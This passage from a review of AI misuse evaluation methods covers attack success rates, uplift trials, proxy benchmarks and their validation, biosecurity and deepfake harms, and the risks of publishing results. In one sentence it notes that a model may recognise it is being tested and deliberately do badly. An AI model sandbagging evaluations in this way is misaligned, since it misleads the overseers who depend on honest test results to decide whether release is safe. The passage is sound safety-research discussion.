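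Clean results still have some value under Kaur's argument. If the dangerous model failed on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, the same 520 clean results would reduce the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 7%. Large prompt sets are therefore useful in testing for common harms but much less so for rare, catastrophic ones.

The published remedy is to use stronger attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to vary how much training participants get, which tools they have, how much computing power the model can use and whether participants can practise with it. These choices may have mattered in Active Site's trial, where 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do.

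A clean result is more convincing when the attackers are stronger, but nobody knows the true value of q<sub>1</sub> for a danger that has not yet appeared. Both Kaur and Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. These problems do not favour proxies, because an unskilled tester or an uncooperative model can lower a knowledge score just as easily.

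### Tests too dangerous to run or publish

Some real tests would cause the harm they are meant to prevent. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, rules out laboratory validation of dangerous designs because doing so would recreate the threat. Google DeepMind also accepts that ethics or cost may prevent end-to-end tests. Trials with human participants are expensive, slow and ethically constrained even when the tasks are harmless, so *BioTIER* (2026) argues that they cannot replace tests of the model alone.

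Evaluators mostly avoid causing harm by testing attacks on harmless substitutes. *AgentCyberRange*, for example, runs all its targets locally and restricts the AI systems to them. This works well for cyberattacks, although isolation can fail, as it did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Substitutes work less well for fraud, because people who have consented to a test may be warier than usual. They work least well for biological weapons, because the harmless task has to leave out whatever makes the real one dangerous.

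Getting permission is another problem with testing on live systems. A bank can let testers attack its voice check, but that permission doesn't cover customers whose accounts they enter or other companies whose equipment they disrupt. Vahl largely avoided this problem by attacking her own accounts.

Detailed results can help attackers as well as defenders. For example, a bank could use a report that one kind of spoof gets through 40% of the time to fix the weakness, but a criminal could use it to choose an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes register sensitive studies in advance, review their methods and store the data with restricted access. For the Active Site trial, an advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative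 on the board.

Restricted access is a reasonable compromise, but it makes errors harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier chatbot studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Proxies have the same problem, since evaluators also have to keep dangerous question sets private.

### Harm without a safeguard to defeat

A fabricated sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The harm does not depend on getting past an identity check or persuading anyone to send money, so an evaluator cannot calculate an attack success rate without redefining success as producing or sharing the image.

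Ho and colleagues, who want to score whether a deepfake call leads to a harmful action, accept this limit. They do not claim that preventing deception is the right goal for all synthetic media, and they still see a role for detection software in content moderation and forensic work. A website's filter is a kind of downstream safeguard, and a tester could measure how many images get past it. But the filter acts only after the image exists, and it does nothing about copies that people share privately.

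For harms like this, the developer's refusal may be the most important safeguard, and the share of requests a model fulfils is much closer to the harm than it is for bank fraud. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying this share by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

In their example, an old Claude model refused 84.8% of test requests for sexual content, and such requests made up 5.93% of a sample of real chatbot use. The formula gives about nine fulfilled requests per 1,000, but their table lists 1.2 per 1,000, which does not match their inputs. The category is also far broader than fabricated images of real people, so the example only illustrates the method.

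Counting fulfilled requests treats all harms as equal. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Scoring how real an image looks would not measure severity either, because a crude image that spreads through a school may do more damage than a flawless one that nobody sees.

### What would show that a proxy works?

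Floor effects and ethical limits are good reasons to use proxies, but they do not show that any particular proxy predicts harm. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise three common kinds of proxy.

Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) often correlate with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. Fixed questions also don't measure what people achieve over a long exchange with a model.

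Annotation means asking people to rate outputs, as Google did when experts judged answers to 50 adversarial questions. The raters' knowledge and biases affect the scores, and the raters never try to use the answers. Red-teaming is closer to an attack, but red-teamers usually stop when the model produces something harmful. They rarely compare the result with what they could have done using a search engine.

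Their alternative is the harmful capability uplift ratio, U, which divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it. They also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. If nobody succeeds without AI, U becomes infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, that warning could easily be false, because one success among 77 people with AI and none among 76 without it would make U infinite, and chance could explain that difference.

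Published uplift studies do not yet provide strong evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, most of them by AI developers. Four do not give the number of participants, and only one shares its data.

Medical researchers have long faced the same question about proxies. They sometimes measure a biological marker, such as a blood test result, instead of survival. Patients with better results may live longer on average, but a drug that improves the results may not help anyone live longer.

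*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this reasoning to changes in AI products. Across many comparable changes, the effect of each change on the proxy has to predict its effect on the real outcome. An automated judge that agrees with people about individual answers may not meet this requirement. In biology, an AI model could improve everyone's protocols without improving their laboratory work, even if people who write better protocols also do better laboratory work. The written score would then be a poor guide to uplift.

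This kind of validation takes a lot of data. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the proxy explains 60% of the variation in outcomes, but noisy measurements make it appear to explain only 24%. Schultzberg also analysed 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. The proxy predicted the outcome so poorly that the proposed decision rule required a real test for every change. These were product experiments, so they do not show that misuse proxies are equally poor.

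Even a validated proxy needs occasional checks. If developers run laboratory trials only when question scores are high, they will not find out whether low scores still indicate low risk. Schultzberg proposes picking some cases at random for a real test, whatever the proxy predicts.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a validation method specifically for misuse. Researchers would describe each task by features such as the expertise, materials and time it requires, then calculate how similar the proxy task is to the dangerous one. They would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

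The required standard is unclear. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. The worked example uses assumed numbers to give one proxy an 88% chance of being valid. With the same numbers, a proxy with no similarity to the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance.

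Validating a proxy directly is also circular, because it requires measuring uplift on the task that is too dangerous to test. Vaccaro and colleagues propose starting with pairs of safe tasks and extending the results to dangerous ones. That is probably the best available approach, but extending the results still assumes that the relationship found in the safe tasks holds for the dangerous task.

### Has anyone validated a misuse proxy?

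No published study appears to have fully validated a misuse proxy by measuring effects on both the proxy and the outcome across many models or tasks. Some have checked part of the connection between the two.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could write instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine and harmless procedure. Software scored the instructions in a simulation. The researchers then ran instructions from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, on a real robot in three experiments. Sequencing confirmed that all three produced the intended DNA.

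The model succeeded more often on the real robot than in the simulation, probably because a human assistant passed error messages back to it until the instructions ran. So the simulation, if anything, understated what the model could do with a little help. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Liu and colleagues also tested only a model that had scored well in the simulation, so they could not tell whether lower-scoring models would do worse on the real robot.

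Other evidence is less favourable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based work from about 5% to over 17%, which makes U about 3.4. (The paper's larger figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds.) U was only 0.79 for the three central laboratory tasks at Active Site, but the people, tasks and models differed, so comparing the two results does not directly test the proxy. The advantage from AI also disappeared on one set of computer-based virology questions, perhaps because both groups had received the key scientific paper.

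*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were. It also warns that a model can solve some biological benchmarks by using simple patterns, such as sequence length, without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares scores across about 20 models, which is closer to what validation requires. After adjusting for general knowledge, it reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.37 between three safety scores and a separate measure of misaligned behaviour. With so few models, even 0.37 is consistent with no relationship. Because the outcome was models' behaviour in another test, the correlations also don't show whether the scores predict people's success in causing harm.

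Developers still have to make release decisions with proxies like these. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus more than Kimi K3 did. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain, and nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory. Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

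However, Reflection also concludes that neither model offers novices material help, citing the small sample and an outlier. These make the effect uncertain but don't show that it is absent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend supporting a claim of no meaningful uplift with an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then show that the true effect is probably smaller. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.
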